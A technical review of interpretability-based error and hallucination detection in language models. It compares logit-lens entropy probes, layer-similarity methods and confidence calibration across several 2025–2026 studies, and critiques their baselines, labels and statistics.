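Sometimes there is no earlier right answer to recover. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (Jiao, Wang and Hu, 2026) used tasks that a model can solve only by learning a rule from the prompt, such as which arithmetic operation a symbol stands for. One false example among several true ones reduced accuracy by 16 points on average. In the logit lens, the probabilities of the true and false rules were both almost zero until the late layers, where they rose together. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) found that many wrong answers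 form at about the depth where right answers first appear, and the model never revises them.

### Detecting a corrupted step without predicting failure

Even a nearly perfect detector of trouble inside a model may not predict wrong answers. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) built 500 arithmetic problems with two to four steps. They replaced the model's answer to an earlier step with a wrong one, for example by adding one or multiplying by ten, and let the model continue. They tested four Qwen and Llama models, one of them with and without extended reasoning.

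A linear probe on the hidden vectors distinguished corrupted from clean contexts with an AUROC above 0.98 in every case. Its AUROC was still at least 0.916 on kinds of error that were missing from its training set. Output entropy was much less useful. The highest entropy of any output token had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 in both Llama models.

The models' own statements did not indicate which answers were wrong either. Without extended reasoning, the models never hedged. When asked for a confidence score, they gave scores clustered at the two ends of the scale, and answers with very high confidence were wrong about as often as those with very low confidence.

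Yet the same probe had an AUROC of only 0.47 to 0.53 for predicting which corrupted contexts would lead to failure. For example, suppose the probe gives all 100 clean contexts a score of 0.1 and all 100 corrupted ones a score of 0.9. Its AUROC for detecting corruption is 1. If 10 of the corrupted contexts lead to failure, they have the same score as the other 90, so the AUROC for predicting failure is 0.5. The probe detects a mistake in the input, but whether the final answer is wrong depends on what the model does next.

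Two features of the test limit how far this result generalizes. First, the team trained the probe to detect corruption, and a probe trained on failures might do better. Second, the team counted a failure only when the model got the clean version of a problem right and the corrupted version wrong. Without extended reasoning, the models solved only 23 to 31 percent of the clean problems, so most corrupted contexts counted as non-failures because the model couldn't solve even the clean version. The near-chance AUROC therefore doesn't measure how well the probe predicts wrong answers in general.

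Goel and colleagues also had the models redo the suspicious step. The probe then flagged 32 to 39 percent of cases, down from 96 to 100 percent, but accuracy did not improve in proportion. They conclude that corruption can be decoded from the hidden vectors, but do not conclude that it causes the wrong answers through the direction the probe reads.

### Tokens that rise late

In *LayerLens*, a master's project at the University at Buffalo, Rathi (2026) used the timing of predictions to look for errors. Rathi ran 2,500 text samples through the 28-layer Qwen3-0.6B and tracked the logit-lens rank of the token that actually came next. In the Late Rise pattern, this token ranks poorly through most of the model and climbs sharply only in the last quarter of the layers. The model's final prediction was wrong for 86.1 percent of tokens with this pattern.

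This figure comes from a lenient scoring rule, which counts a prediction as correct if it matches the actual word, is a listed synonym, or has a sufficiently similar embedding. The embedding criterion is unreliable because opposites had more similar embeddings than synonyms in this model, so some opposites may have counted as correct.

The report gives no comparable error rate for other tokens, so the 86.1 percent for Late Rise tokens is hard to interpret. It does report how often the correct token ranked first in at least one layer, which was 27.8 percent for Late Rise tokens, 47.4 percent for tokens that rose early and 41.5 percent for the rest. Most Late Rise tokens therefore never ranked first, which looks more like an incomplete repair than an overwritten answer. But at most 13.9 percent were correct at the end, so at least another 13.9 percent must have ranked first at some layer and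 then dropped to a lower rank.

The pattern also can't serve as a warning in its present form, because computing it requires the actual next token. Rathi's uncertainty score has the same problem. It depends mostly on how many layers had the right token in their top ten, so it already contains part of the answer. The score had an AUROC of 0.815, compared with 0.778 for the final softmax probability, but where that probability was between 0.4 and 0.6, the score reached only 0.601 and softmax 0.837. Late Rise tokens also had a very low final probability, 0.035 on average, so their low reliability was also visible in the output.

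Word type may explain part of the pattern. In Qwen3-0.6B, the rank of conjunctions stopped changing at around layer 22 on average, and the rank of proper nouns at around layer 28. Proper nouns and verbs are also harder to predict than function words such as "the". The correct verb did not rank first at any layer in 81 percent of cases, compared with 33 percent for determiners. A score based on late settling could therefore appear to detect errors when it mainly detects proper nouns and verbs. Comparing right and wrong predictions within each word type would test this.

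*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* found a similar order in two larger models. With the tuned lens, determiners first became the top prediction at around layer 5, and nouns, verbs and adjectives closer to layer 20. By contrast, *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that more complex problems do not shift computation to deeper layers. The depth a model uses may depend more on the kind of token than on the difficulty of the problem.

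### Repair is the ordinary case

On ordinary text, later layers mostly improve predictions. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* reports that the final layer replaces roughly 60 to 80 percent of the top guesses from early layers. On multiple-choice questions, the first half of the model ranks the valid options at the top, and the second half chooses between them. On a sentiment task, Pythia-6.9B ranked "positive" above "negative" on average until the last layer, so exiting early would have labelled most reviews positive. The calibrated accuracy in the false-examples study removes this kind of bias.

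A model can also rely on its late layers to follow an instruction. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined prompts that forbid a particular word. When the model avoided the word, the word's probability rose until about layer 25 of 28 and then fell. When the model used the word anyway, the probability kept rising. Exiting at layer 25 would therefore stop the model before it had suppressed the word.

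Overwriting and repair both contribute to the difference in accuracy between an intermediate layer ℓ and the output:

accuracy(final) − accuracy(ℓ) = share repaired − share overwritten

Here "repaired" means wrong at layer ℓ and right at the end, and "overwritten" means the reverse. In GPT-J with false examples, overwriting after layer 16 exceeded repair by 10.3 points. With true examples, repair exceeded overwriting by 1.5 points. If a fraction f of prompts had false examples, early exit would raise overall accuracy when

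10.3 f > 1.5 (1 − f)

which holds when f is above about 13 percent. Few real workloads are likely to contain that many prompts full of consistently false examples.

### Why early exit is not a general remedy

Most newer models lose much more accuracy than older ones when they stop early. In *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) tested an idealized rule that can compare each layer's logits with the final ones before deciding whether to stop. They measured the largest share of layers each model could skip while losing at most about five points of accuracy. On MMLU, that share was 4.7 percent for Llama-2-7B but only 0.2 percent for Llama-3-8B, 0.3 percent for Llama 4 Scout and 0.1 percent for Qwen3-8B. GPT-OSS-20B was an exception, at 7.3 percent.

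In this experiment, layers rarely match the output until very near the end, which leaves little room for a fixed early exit that preserves the model's normal performance. The experiment does not measure how often models overwrite correct answers, because the rule stops only where a layer already resembles the output, so it never stops at a layer that is right when the output is wrong.

A selective exit would have to detect when an earlier layer's answer is better than the final one. The earlier layer's confidence is a poor guide, since it can be far too high before the late correction described above.

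An error detector can flag the final answer as less reliable when it differs from the earlier one, without choosing between them.

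## Error detectors built from entropy at every layer

A detector can measure entropy at every layer instead of relying on one chosen layer. A probe trained on labeled answers then learns which entropy patterns accompany errors. *TriLens*, published in June 2026, does this with three entropies per layer.

### From an answer to a score

Suppose someone uses Llama-3-8B to check the answer "hydrogen gas" to the hydrochloric acid question. The method has five steps:

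1. Feed the question and the answer to the model together, in one forward pass. The model writes nothing.
2. At each layer, take the attention update, the feed-forward update and the residual stream after both. Decode each one with the logit lens.
3. Compute the entropy of each distribution and discard the distribution itself.
4. Join the entropies into one vector. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers, so the vector has 96 numbers. Qwen2.5-7B gives 84 numbers and Gemma-2-9B gives 126.
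5. Pass the vector to a probe, which returns a score between 0 and 1.

Step 3 discards the distributions because storing all 96 for Llama would take about 49 megabytes per token position. An answer usually has several tokens, and the paper describes how it gets one vector per answer only as "a fixed readout rule", so it is unclear whether the entropies come from one token or from an average over several.

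The simpler of the paper's two probes is logistic regression:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + w₁f₁ + … + w₉₆f₉₆)))

Here f₁ to f₉₆ are the entropies, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. If a high score means "probably wrong", a positive weight makes high entropy at that point a sign of error. Weights can also be negative, so high entropy isn't always a sign of error. The other probe is a small neural network, which can also learn how the entropies interact. For example, attention entropy might matter only when the stream's entropy is low.

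### Results against earlier detectors

The team tested three instruction-tuned models on four question-answering sets. HaluEval and HotpotQA supply supporting text with each question, as does SQuAD2.0, in which some questions have no answer in the passage. The TriviaQA questions came without any text. The team drew 10,000 examples from each set, half labelled correct and half hallucinated, and trained a separate probe for each model and dataset on 80 percent of them. The table gives the neural network's AUROC on the rest, with the figure for ICR Probe in brackets:

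| Model | HaluEval | SQuAD2.0 | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.928 (0.844) | 0.927 (0.814) | 0.943 (0.841) | 0.911 (0.800) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.905 (0.808) | 0.906 (0.738) | 0.924 (0.787) | 0.810 (0.775) |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.914 (0.767) | 0.917 (0.757) | 0.943 (0.791) | 0.886 (0.740) |

The detector outperforms ICR Probe by an average of 12.1 points. Of the six baselines, only SAPLMA, an older classifier that takes hidden vectors directly as input, outperformed it, and only with Qwen on TriviaQA, where SAPLMA reached 0.830.

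*ICR Probe* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) also uses one number per layer, but the number is a divergence rather than an entropy. It compares where a layer's attention goes with where the layer's whole update points, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average KL divergence of two distributions from their midpoint. If the update points mostly towards the tokens that receive attention, attention probably drove it. Otherwise, the feed-forward block probably added something different.

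The ICR Probe figures in *TriLens* may come from Zhang and colleagues' earlier paper. For Gemma, they match the published figures to four decimal places on all four datasets. *TriLens* presents them as results of its own runs on its own samples, but such a match would be very unlikely by chance. Zhang and colleagues also list the original SQuAD, not SQuAD2.0. For the other two models, *TriLens* gives two slightly different sets of ICR Probe figures, one of which again matches the published set exactly. If the figures do come from the earlier paper, the two detectors probably didn't score the same answers, and part of the 12.1-point difference may reflect easier test examples.

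The comparison with output uncertainty is also uneven, because the probe learned from thousands of labelled examples while output entropy is a single number that needs no training. Averaged over the tokens, output entropy had an AUROC between 0.59 and 0.74. When the output baseline is stronger, hidden states can add much less. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) found that adding them to such a baseline raised AUROC by only about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple choice.

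### What the three entropies contribute

Most of the signal is already in the residual stream's entropy. The ablations averaged AUROC over all twelve combinations of model and dataset:

| Entropies given to the probe | Logistic regression | Neural network, main runs |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 0.814 | 0.868 |
| Residual stream and attention update | not reported | 0.897 |
| Residual stream and feed-forward update | not reported | 0.893 |
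| All three | 0.878 | 0.909 |

The update entropies therefore help, even though they do not come from next-token predictions. In Gemma, the attention update was more useful than the feed-forward update on all four datasets, while in Llama each was more useful on two. Adding a measure of how much the two readouts disagree raised AUROC by only 0.001 on average. This suggests that the spread of each readout matters more than whether the two favour the same tokens.

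Using all three entropies also triples the number of inputs. To control for this, the team gave the probe three copies of the residual-stream entropies, which changed logistic regression's AUROC by at most 0.0001. But that result was almost guaranteed, because three copies of a number f contribute w₁f + w₂f + w₃f, which is the same as one copy with weight w₁ + w₂ + w₃.

In a more convincing control, the team compressed all three sets of entropies to one number per layer with principal component analysis, which keeps the combinations that vary most. A neural network using these numbers averaged 0.853, compared with 0.817 using the same number of residual-stream entropies. The extra readouts therefore contain useful information of their own.

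Small differences between runs still need to be interpreted cautiously. In these control runs, the neural network averaged 0.869 with all three entropies, four points below the main runs and slightly below logistic regression. The paper doesn't explain the drop. Giving the network three copies of the same entropies also raised its average from 0.817 to 0.829, although the copies add no information.

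The team also tried a signal based on DoLa, a method that contrasts the distributions of different layers to make a model's text more factual. They measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between each layer's distribution and the final layer's, then trained the same network on these divergences. Averaged over the four datasets, the divergences scored 0.844, compared with 0.914 for the three entropies. Adding the divergences to the entropies raised the score only to 0.915.

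That comparison favours entropy, because it uses three entropy readings per layer but only one divergence. The scores in this test closely match those for Llama-3-8B, whose residual-stream entropies alone averaged 0.884 in the ablation. On TriviaQA, those entropies scored 0.854, slightly below the divergences' 0.868. With one reading per layer, entropy still has an overall advantage, but it is about half as large.

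The divergences did worst on HaluEval, with 0.762. *TriLens* attributes this to intermediate layers having already converged on the final distribution, leaving little divergence to measure. If so, the residual stream's entropy at those layers must also be close to the output entropy, which would then provide much of the same signal on HaluEval.

### Who wrote the wrong answers

The main caveat is that these tests are not primarily about the models' own mistakes. *TriLens* uses teacher forcing throughout and takes its HaluEval and SQuAD2.0 labels from the datasets. For HotpotQA and TriviaQA, it mentions only a preprocessing pipeline and doesn't state who wrote the wrong answers.

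Teacher forcing is harmless when the model generated the text itself. CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023) point out in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* that feeding a prompt and response back to the model can reconstruct the hidden states behind the response. The problem arises when the wrong answer comes from another source. If a model would predict "hydrogen chloride" but is given "helium", its layers may show a conflict between the two. If the model itself generates "hydrogen gas" with a probability of 0.98, there may be no such conflict to detect. A test built from errors the model didn't generate could therefore leave out its confident errors, which are the most important to detect.

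CH-Wang and colleagues found that this difference matters for probes on hidden vectors. They had Llama-2-13B write summaries, dialogue replies and restaurant descriptions, and human annotators marked the unsupported passages. They also created artificial errors, for example by changing the source facts so that they no longer matched an existing reply. Probes trained on the artificial errors were poor at detecting the model's own errors. Entropy probes might transfer better, but the *TriLens* experiments don't test this.

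Perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is to the model, had an AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.59 on HaluEval. If the entropy detectors worked only because the model assigns low probability to wrong answers written by others, perplexity should have detected those answers easily too. Its low AUROC is evidence against that explanation. However, if perplexity was computed over the passage and question as well as the answer, a long passage could have masked the low probability of a short answer.

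HaluEval's labels may be easy to separate for other reasons. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) measured how widely attention was spread over the input at the last token. In the first block of Llama-3.1-8B, this measure alone had an AUROC of 0.941 on HaluEval, higher than the 0.914 for all 96 entropies in the older Llama-3-8B. The paper attributes this to attention concentrating on the relevant words when the passage supports the answer. The effect disappeared on datasets without a supporting passage. A detector may therefore score well on HaluEval by picking up whether the answer matches the passage, which is useful for checking answers against documents but is weak evidence that it can detect errors in factual recall.

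SQuAD2.0 raises a different problem because its built-in labels separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones. A detector trained on them may learn to predict whether a question is answerable, which can be a poor guide to errors when a model can decline to answer.

The balanced labels also matter because the share of wrong answers affects how useful a warning is, though it doesn't by itself affect AUROC. Suppose a detector flags 80 percent of wrong answers and 10 percent of right ones. If half of all answers are wrong, 89 percent of its warnings are justified, compared with 30 percent if only 5 percent of answers are wrong.

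### Entropy features on the model's own answers

*LLM Microscope*, from October 2025, avoids the authorship problem because its six models wrote their own answers to TriviaQA and MMLU questions. GPT-4o judged any TriviaQA answer that didn't exactly match the key.

For each lens, the classifier was a random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees. Its inputs were the features described earlier, such as entropy and the rank of the chosen token, from every layer and token position.

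The paper's best-known result is that the first output token is enough to predict correctness with about 75 percent accuracy. Entropy did not earn that figure. It belongs to a separate classifier that read the raw hidden vector at the first answer token, using the best layer for each model. Averaged over the six models, the results were:

| Features | TriviaQA accuracy | TriviaQA AUROC | MMLU accuracy | MMLU AUROC |
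|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (guess the more common outcome) | 63.0% | 0.500 | 62.1% | 0.500 |
| Hidden vector at first answer token | 74.3% | 0.675 | 73.8% | 0.700 |
| Logit-lens features | 76.5% | 0.810 | 72.6% | 0.805 |

The 75 percent accuracy is therefore about 11 or 12 points better than guessing. Lens features were about as accurate and ranked answers much better, but on TriviaQA they also covered later tokens in the answer, so they can't give the same early warning.

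The tuned lens was available only for the three Llama models, and its AUROC was slightly lower than the logit lens's in every case. The largest difference was 0.008 on TriviaQA and 0.028 on MMLU.

The random forest relied most on the final layer's entropy and its negative log-probability for the chosen token, both of which are available from the output. Features from roughly the last five layers also ranked high. But classifiers that used only the earlier layers had higher AUROCs than those that used only the last layer. The earlier layers supply many more features, so this doesn't show that any single earlier layer is better than the last.

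Three of the models also appear in the *TriLens* tests, which allows a rough comparison on TriviaQA. The *LLM Microscope* logit-lens classifier scored lower than *TriLens* for Gemma-2-9B (0.747 against 0.911) and Llama-3-8B (0.790 against 0.886), but higher for Qwen2.5-7B (0.826 against 0.810). The results for Gemma and Llama are consistent with the models' own errors being harder to detect, but the probes, features and samples also differ, so the gaps can't be attributed to authorship with certainty.

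A simpler method, asking the model how confident it was in its answer, sometimes performed almost as well. On TriviaQA, it had an AUROC of 0.783 with Llama-3-8B but only 0.512 and 0.537 with the two Llama 2 models.

### Comparing the layers' text with the output

Entropy doesn't depend on which tokens are likely, so it can't show whether an earlier layer favoured the same answer as the output. Subramani, Eisner and colleagues (2025) measured that agreement directly in *MICE for CATs*. They studied tool calls, in which a model writes a command for other software to run. Some mistakes do little harm, such as looking up the wrong tennis player, but others are serious, such as deleting a whole file system when the user asked to remove one file.

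Their method, MICE, first lets the model write the call. It then takes the top logit-lens token at every position in each layer, giving one string per layer. A separate language model compares each string with the final call using BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning. A classifier then takes these similarities and the model's raw confidence as input, where raw confidence is the product of the output probabilities of the call's relevant tokens. Subramani and colleagues had first tried comparing the layers' probability distributions, but comparing the text worked significantly better.

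The tests covered three Llama models making calls to 50 tools. MICE had a smoothed calibration error between 0.025 and 0.050, compared with 0.184 to 0.312 for raw confidence. But recalibrating the raw confidence on the same training examples did just as well, so using the layers did not clearly improve calibration.

The layers helped more with deciding which calls to run. Suppose a correct call is worth 1, a wrong one costs 9, and doing nothing is worth 0. If p is the probability that the call is correct, running it is worthwhile when

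p − 9(1 − p) > 0

which means p must be above 0.9. At this level of risk, the recalibrated baselines gained nothing. MICE with a random forest gained 0.013 to 0.024 per request. The next table averages the gain over all levels of risk:

| Classifier and features | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best recalibrated confidence | 0.118 | 0.063 | 0.057 |
| Logistic regression, confidence only | 0.120 | 0.064 | 0.057 |
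| Logistic regression, confidence and layers | 0.125 | 0.071 | 0.073 |
| Random forest, layers only | 0.129 | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| Random forest, confidence and layers | 0.144 | 0.104 | 0.095 |

With logistic regression, the layer entropies add between 0.005 and 0.016. The random forest improves on recalibrated confidence by 0.026 to 0.041, even without the confidence feature.

Some of the forest's advantage may come from identifying which of the 50 tools a call uses, since the similarity scores could reveal this and some tools are probably harder than others. When Subramani and colleagues trained on 49 tools and tested on the remaining one, the forest's score fell to 0.096, 0.073 and 0.049, and they found no statistically significant difference from the recalibrated baselines.

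### Averaging layers in a self-rating

Layer readouts can also refine a model's rating of its own answer. Xiao, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs with Expectation of Aggregated Internal Belief*, asked models to rate how likely an answer was to be correct, from 0 to 9. Their method, EAGLE, decodes logits from the last few layers at the position where the model would write the rating, and averages them. It applies softmax to the logits of the ten digits and computes the expected rating:

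confidence = Σ s · p(s), with the sum running over the ratings s from 0 to 9

The result needs dividing by 9 before one can treat it as a probability.

EAGLE improved calibration far more than ranking. Averaged over three datasets, its ECE was 0.031 to 0.140 for four Llama and Qwen models, compared with 0.090 to 0.198 for the best alternative in each case. Its average AUROC was only 0.616 to 0.705, which was 0.011 to 0.070 above the best alternative. The alternatives included semantic entropy and agreement between several sampled answers.

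The ablation shows how much of the calibration gain comes from using more than one layer. The figures are ECE:

| Readout | Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | Qwen2.5 7B, TriviaQA | Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer, most probable rating | 0.279 | 0.254 | 0.316 | 0.098 |
| Last layer, expected rating | 0.188 | 0.227 | 0.305 | 0.085 |
| Several layers, most probable rating | 0.283 | 0.254 | 0.318 | 0.101 |
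| Several layers, expected rating | 0.017 | 0.076 | 0.221 | 0.030 |

Averaging the layers helps only in combination with the expected rating, probably because averaging flattens the distribution. Suppose the last layer gives rating 9 a logit of 4 and rating 0 a logit of 0, while an earlier layer gives both a logit of 0. Ignoring the other ratings, the last layer alone gives a confidence of 0.98. Averaging the two layers gives logits of 2 and 0, which lowers the confidence to 0.88 but leaves 9 as the most probable rating.

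If flattening is the main effect, dividing the last layer's logits by a constant could have much the same effect without using earlier layers. Xiao and colleagues didn't report testing this. They also tuned the method's settings on separate labelled questions, so the number of layers could have played the same role as the constant.

A score can also have low ECE and barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones. For Llama 3 8B on MMLU, EAGLE's ECE was 0.004 but its AUROC was 0.551, close to the constant score in the first section's example. On TriviaQA, however, choosing the answer with the highest EAGLE confidence from five samples raised accuracy from 71.3 to 74.8 percent for Llama and from 67.5 to 69.4 percent for Qwen.

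### Stability of the hidden vectors

The last method compares hidden vectors directly, without decoding the layers. In *Sampling-Free Uncertainty Quantification via Hidden State Dynamics in Language Models* (AAAI 2026), Bu, Zou and colleagues used the logit lens only to motivate their approach, having noticed that confident tokens tend to appear at earlier layers and stay there. To turn this into a score, they measured the cosine similarity s(ℓ) between each layer's hidden vector and the last layer's, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction.

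For each token, the method finds the layer τ at which the curve of similarities bends most sharply. It then computes two quantities:

stability = 1 − variance of s(1), …, s(τ)

convergence = average of s(ℓ) − s(ℓ−1) over the layers after τ

It adds them with equal weight and combines the tokens of an answer using attention weights from one head in the last layer.

The convergence score doesn't quite measure what its name suggests. Adding up the changes after τ cancels everything except the two endpoints, and the last layer's similarity to itself is 1. The formula therefore reduces to

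convergence = (1 − s(τ)) / (L − τ)

A token that moves steadily towards its final vector gets the same score as one that goes back and forth, if both start with the same similarity at the same layer. A lower similarity at τ also raises the score, because the vector has further to go.

Bu and colleagues tested the method on answers generated by six Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, using four question-answering datasets. They report that it beats strong baselines such as semantic entropy by 3 to 8 AUROC points. Against the best baseline for each of the 24 combinations of model and dataset, the gain ranges from 0.5 to 6.6 points and averages 3.2. The method needs only one generation per question, which cut the running time for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from about 25 hours to about one hour on two of the datasets.

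It is less clear that the gain comes from the layers. When the researchers replaced the attention weights with a plain average over tokens, mean AUROC fell from 0.708 to 0.665, slightly below the best baselines at 0.676. The attention weights don't have to add up to 1 across the answer's tokens, so the score may partly measure how much attention the answer receives.

The separate results for stability and convergence are also puzzling. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on SQuAD, stability alone had an AUROC of 0.410 and convergence alone 0.498, so each ranked right answers above wrong ones less than half the time. Their sum reached 0.719. This is possible if the errors of the two scores cancel, but the paper doesn't show that they do. Keeping the attention weights but giving every token the same score would show how much the hidden vectors contribute.

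## Whether intermediate entropy adds to the final distribution

A detector that uses the entropy at every layer also uses the output entropy, so a high AUROC alone doesn't show that the earlier layers contributed anything.

### A test for added value

Testing for such a contribution takes two probes that differ only in whether they receive the intermediate entropies:

1. Let a model write its own answers to several thousand questions, and mark each answer right or wrong.
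2. For each answer, record detailed features of the final distribution, such as its entropy, the ten highest token probabilities, the gap between the top two logits and the probability of the chosen token.
3. Record the intermediate entropies at the same token positions.
4. Divide the questions into a training set and a test set, so that no question appears in both.
5. Train one probe on the final features alone, and another of the same type on the final features plus the intermediate entropies.
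6. Compare the two probes on the test set.

The gain is

gain = loss(final features) − loss(final features and intermediate entropies)

where the loss is the average negative log-probability that a probe gives to the true label. This estimates the last term of the chain rule given earlier, restricted to what such a probe can use. The difference in AUROC shows whether the ranking improves as well.

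The features taken from the final distribution have to be detailed. Otherwise, intermediate entropy can improve the predictions just by supplying information that the final distribution also contains but the features left out. Suppose the first probe receives only the average output entropy over a twenty-token answer, while the errors depend on the one token that names the gas. Adding that token's entropy at layer 25 would improve the predictions, but so would adding its output entropy.

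Another test is to pair each wrong answer with a right answer of almost identical final probability, then count how often the wrong one has the higher intermediate entropy. A rate of 50 percent means that the entropy adds no information beyond the final probability. With 500 pairs, chance can move the rate by four points, so a result of 52 percent would be weak evidence that it does.

### A signal that predicts errors but adds nothing

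In this invented example, a model gives 200 answers, half with a final confidence of 0.9 and half with 0.6:

| Final confidence | Entropy at layer 20 | Correct | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | low | 72 | 8 | 90% |
| 0.9 | high | 18 | 2 | 90% |
| 0.6 | low | 12 | 8 | 60% |
| 0.6 | high | 48 | 32 | 60% |

Entropy at layer 20 predicts errors with an AUROC of 0.62, so it passes the test for the weakest claim. Of the 100 answers with low entropy, 84 are correct, compared with 66 of the 100 with high entropy.

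Final confidence alone predicts errors with an AUROC of 0.70, and adding intermediate entropy leaves it at 0.70. Within each confidence group, accuracy is the same whether the entropy is low or high, so the entropy's AUROC there is exactly 0.5. The entropy predicts errors only because it tends to be high when final confidence is low.

Real data could easily look like this, since a model that is unsure at the output was often unsure a few layers earlier too.

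### Confident answers

Intermediate entropy would be most valuable for answers that look certain at the output. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied such answers in five base models and their instruction-tuned versions. They asked 22,267 questions from PopQA and TriviaQA and counted an answer as confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95. Instruction-tuned models gave 10 to 35 times as many confident wrong answers as their base models. The exact factor is uncertain, since the paper gives 14 for Mistral-7B in one table and 26 in another, but the increase is large in both.

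The team then took 500 confident errors and 500 confident correct answers from each of two instruction-tuned models, and tested how well six scores separated them:

| Score | Mistral-7B AUROC | Qwen3-8B AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Final-layer entropy | 0.686 | 0.732 |
| Top probability | 0.661 | 0.723 |
| Gap between the top two final logits | 0.609 | 0.697 |
| Rise in that gap from layers 8–16 to layers 24–32 | 0.622 | 0.592 |
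| Layer at which the answer settles | 0.608 | 0.499 |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.535 | 0.516 |

Final-layer entropy was the best score for both models. When the team discarded the 20 percent of confident answers with the highest final-layer entropy, accuracy rose from 74.6 to 77.7 percent for Mistral and from 73.8 to 79.3 percent for Qwen.

However, none of the six scores is an intermediate entropy, and only the rise in the logit gap and the settling layer use earlier layers. The result therefore shows that final entropy beats these two measures of depth, but not that it beats entropy at layer 20 or that layer 20 adds no information.

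The paper reports that entropy at layer 16 differs by 2.72 standard deviations between instruction-tuned and base models. This very large difference is easy to misread as one between right and wrong answers.

The results also show that it is hard to match answers on confidence. All 1,000 answers for each model had an average probability of at least 0.95, yet top probability still separated right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.661 or 0.723. In Mistral, for example, the first token's top probability averaged 0.971 for right answers and 0.948 for wrong ones. An intermediate score could therefore look useful in this group by tracking the remaining differences in confidence, which may partly explain the settling layer's 0.608 for Mistral. A proper check would need much narrower confidence bands, such as 0.990 to 0.991.

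Narrow bands require a lot of data. By the paper's main count, Mistral gave confident wrong answers to about 6 percent of the questions, so collecting 500 such answers takes roughly 8,000 questions before any matching.

Huang and colleagues conclude that confident errors show "no early warning signal" inside the model. Under the logit lens, average entropy followed nearly the same path across layers for confident right and wrong answers. It stayed above 2 nats through layer 26 of Mistral's 32 layers, then fell to almost zero within a few layers. This is some evidence against a large difference in intermediate entropy, but the paper reports no AUROC for it, and groups with similar averages can still differ enough to help a classifier.

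Their own probes also count against the conclusion. They trained linear classifiers on the hidden vectors of three versions of Mistral-7B, using 2,000 confident right answers and 2,000 confident wrong ones. The AUROC was about 0.73 to 0.74 at layer 8, 0.75 to 0.78 at layer 16, and 0.80 to 0.82 at layer 31. So the middle layers contain information that helps identify confident errors, even if the average entropy curves don't show it. It is less clear that this applies to a model's own errors, because the base version made only 97 confident errors by the main count, so most of the 2,000 presumably came from other models.

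### The last few layers

If the last layer separates right from wrong answers best, earlier layers have less room to improve on it, though they could still add information. In *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering*, Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026) measured this separation at each of the last three layers. Their models wrote short chains of reasoning before answering questions on arithmetic, algebra and common sense.

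Their score is also based on the logit lens, but it is not entropy. It takes the normalized vector z at a layer, finds the unembedding row w of the lens's top token, and computes

score = (w · z)² / ‖z‖²

The score is high when the vector points strongly towards the top token. Unlike entropy, it depends on the other tokens only through the choice of which one is on top. The AUROCs for predicting a correct answer, from the last layer backwards, were:

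| Dataset | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Qwen-2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.749, 0.692, 0.653 | 0.754, 0.753, 0.659 | 0.712, 0.743, 0.628 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.608, 0.565, 0.553 | 0.628, 0.589, 0.576 | 0.691, 0.687, 0.655 |
| StrategyQA | 0.523, 0.508, 0.516 | 0.613, 0.552, 0.571 | 0.746, 0.737, 0.677 |
| AQuA | 0.503, 0.529, 0.538 | 0.765, 0.696, 0.623 | 0.756, 0.779, 0.629 |

The last layer was best in nine of the twelve cases. The two most interesting exceptions are in the largest model, where the second-to-last layer did better on GSM8K and AQuA. But that model got only about 112 GSM8K questions and 63 AQuA questions wrong, so differences of two or three points may be noise.

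Liu and colleagues use the earlier layers to change the model's answers. Their method moves the residual stream at several upper layers a small step in the direction that raises the score. This raised the accuracy of the 1-billion-parameter Llama by 2.6 points over all four datasets, and by 14.4 points on the 5 percent of answers with the lowest confidence. They note that the method can reinforce errors that already have high confidence. The gains show that the score is useful for steering, but they don't show that it contains information about correctness beyond what is in the final distribution.

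The layer-by-layer figures only cover models of up to 14 billion parameters. The team also steered Qwen3-32B, which gained less than half a point on three datasets and nothing on AQuA, but they did not report AUROC for its layers. The strongest current models are probably much larger and reason at far greater length, so the last layer's lead in these small models is weak evidence that it also leads in the strongest ones.

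### How the best depth varies

*TriLens* covers the whole depth of a model and does use entropy. Besides its full detector, it tests the residual stream's entropy at each layer alone and reports the best layer for each model and dataset. Layer numbers start at 0, so the last layer is 27 for Qwen2.5-7B, 31 for Llama-3-8B and 41 for Gemma-2-9B:

| Dataset | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
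| HaluEval | layer 21 (0.633) | layer 10 (0.727) | layer 1 (0.699) |
| SQuAD2.0 | layer 4 (0.733) | layer 11 (0.754) | layer 2 (0.749) |
| HotpotQA | layer 27 (0.760) | layer 31 (0.864) | layer 40 (0.788) |
| TriviaQA | layer 27 (0.720) | layer 31 (0.834) | layer 40 (0.803) |

On TriviaQA, where the model has to recall the answer without supporting text, the best layer is the last or the one before it. *TriLens* suggests that models resolve this kind of recall in late layers. On HaluEval and SQuAD2.0, which supply supporting text, the best layer is often early or in the middle. HotpotQA also supplies supporting text but peaks at the end in all three models, so supporting text can't be the whole explanation.

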